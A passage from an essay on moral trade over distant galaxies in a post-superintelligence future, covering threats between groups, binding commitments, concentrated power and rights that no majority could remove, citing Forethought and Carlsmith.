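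The gains from moral trade therefore depend on how many people end up like group A in the first row. Forethought expects some people to start wanting galaxies once they have satisfied their ordinary wants, so group A may shrink as people grow richer. This is a reason to agree on a division early, while most people would gladly give up the distant galaxies for a better life at home. But an early division would bind people who had never agreed to it and might have wanted more.

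A may also care about what B does far away, even if A wants nothing there for itself. Most people would object to a galaxy of torture chambers, however distant. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that they might also be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be a vast population with lives barely worth living. The deal in the first row would then need conditions on how B could use its galaxies, which would make the galaxies less valuable to B.

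### Threats and concentrated power

A group that can't gain by trading may try threats. Suppose A controls 900 galaxies, B controls 100, and each wants all of them. B thinks a galaxy full of suffering is ten times as bad as an ideal galaxy is good. A threatens to fill two of its own galaxies with suffering unless B hands over 15. If B agrees, it keeps 85. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B keeps all 100 but considers the outcome only as good as having 80 and no suffering. So B has a reason to agree, and A may end up with 915 galaxies without offering anything in return.

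A would have to give up two galaxies to carry out the threat, so B might not believe it. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to trade because the parties wouldn't need to trust each other. But if A can bind itself to keep a promise, it can presumably also bind itself to carry out a threat. B could try to protect itself by committing never to give in, which would make threatening it pointless. If each made its commitment before learning of the other's, the suffering would happen and both would be worse off.

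Threats work best against people who care about what happens to others. B is vulnerable because it cares about suffering in A's galaxies, whereas a group that cared only about its own pleasure would not be. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. A law against threats would help, but some groups might not accept one, and it might not last. Forethought also says there is little public writing on the subject, partly because discussing threats could make them more likely.

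Concentrated power can prevent a deal, because if A had all the power, B would have nothing to trade. A could still let B use the other 999 galaxies without giving up anything it wants, and Carlsmith hopes people and AIs will follow a rule he described to Patel, to be nice when it requires little sacrifice. But B would then depend on A's goodwill. If only a few people rule, some views might not be represented at all. If one person in a thousand holds a certain view, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen rulers holds it is about 1%. With ten thousand rulers, it is almost certain that at least one does.

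A large majority can threaten a deal as much as a dictator can. With 90% of the vote, A could forbid whatever B most wanted to do with its galaxies, perhaps because A found it distasteful. Forethought compares this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which may provide some of the best experiences money can buy if pleasure is all that matters. B would need a right, which no majority could remove, to use its own territory as it wished, except for things like torture.

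Such a right would be a form of lock-in, because it would have to last for as long as it takes to settle the galaxies, which could be millions of years. A's descendants would inherit a border they never agreed to. But they would have less reason to complain than people who inherit fixed values, because they could still decide how to live on their own side of it.
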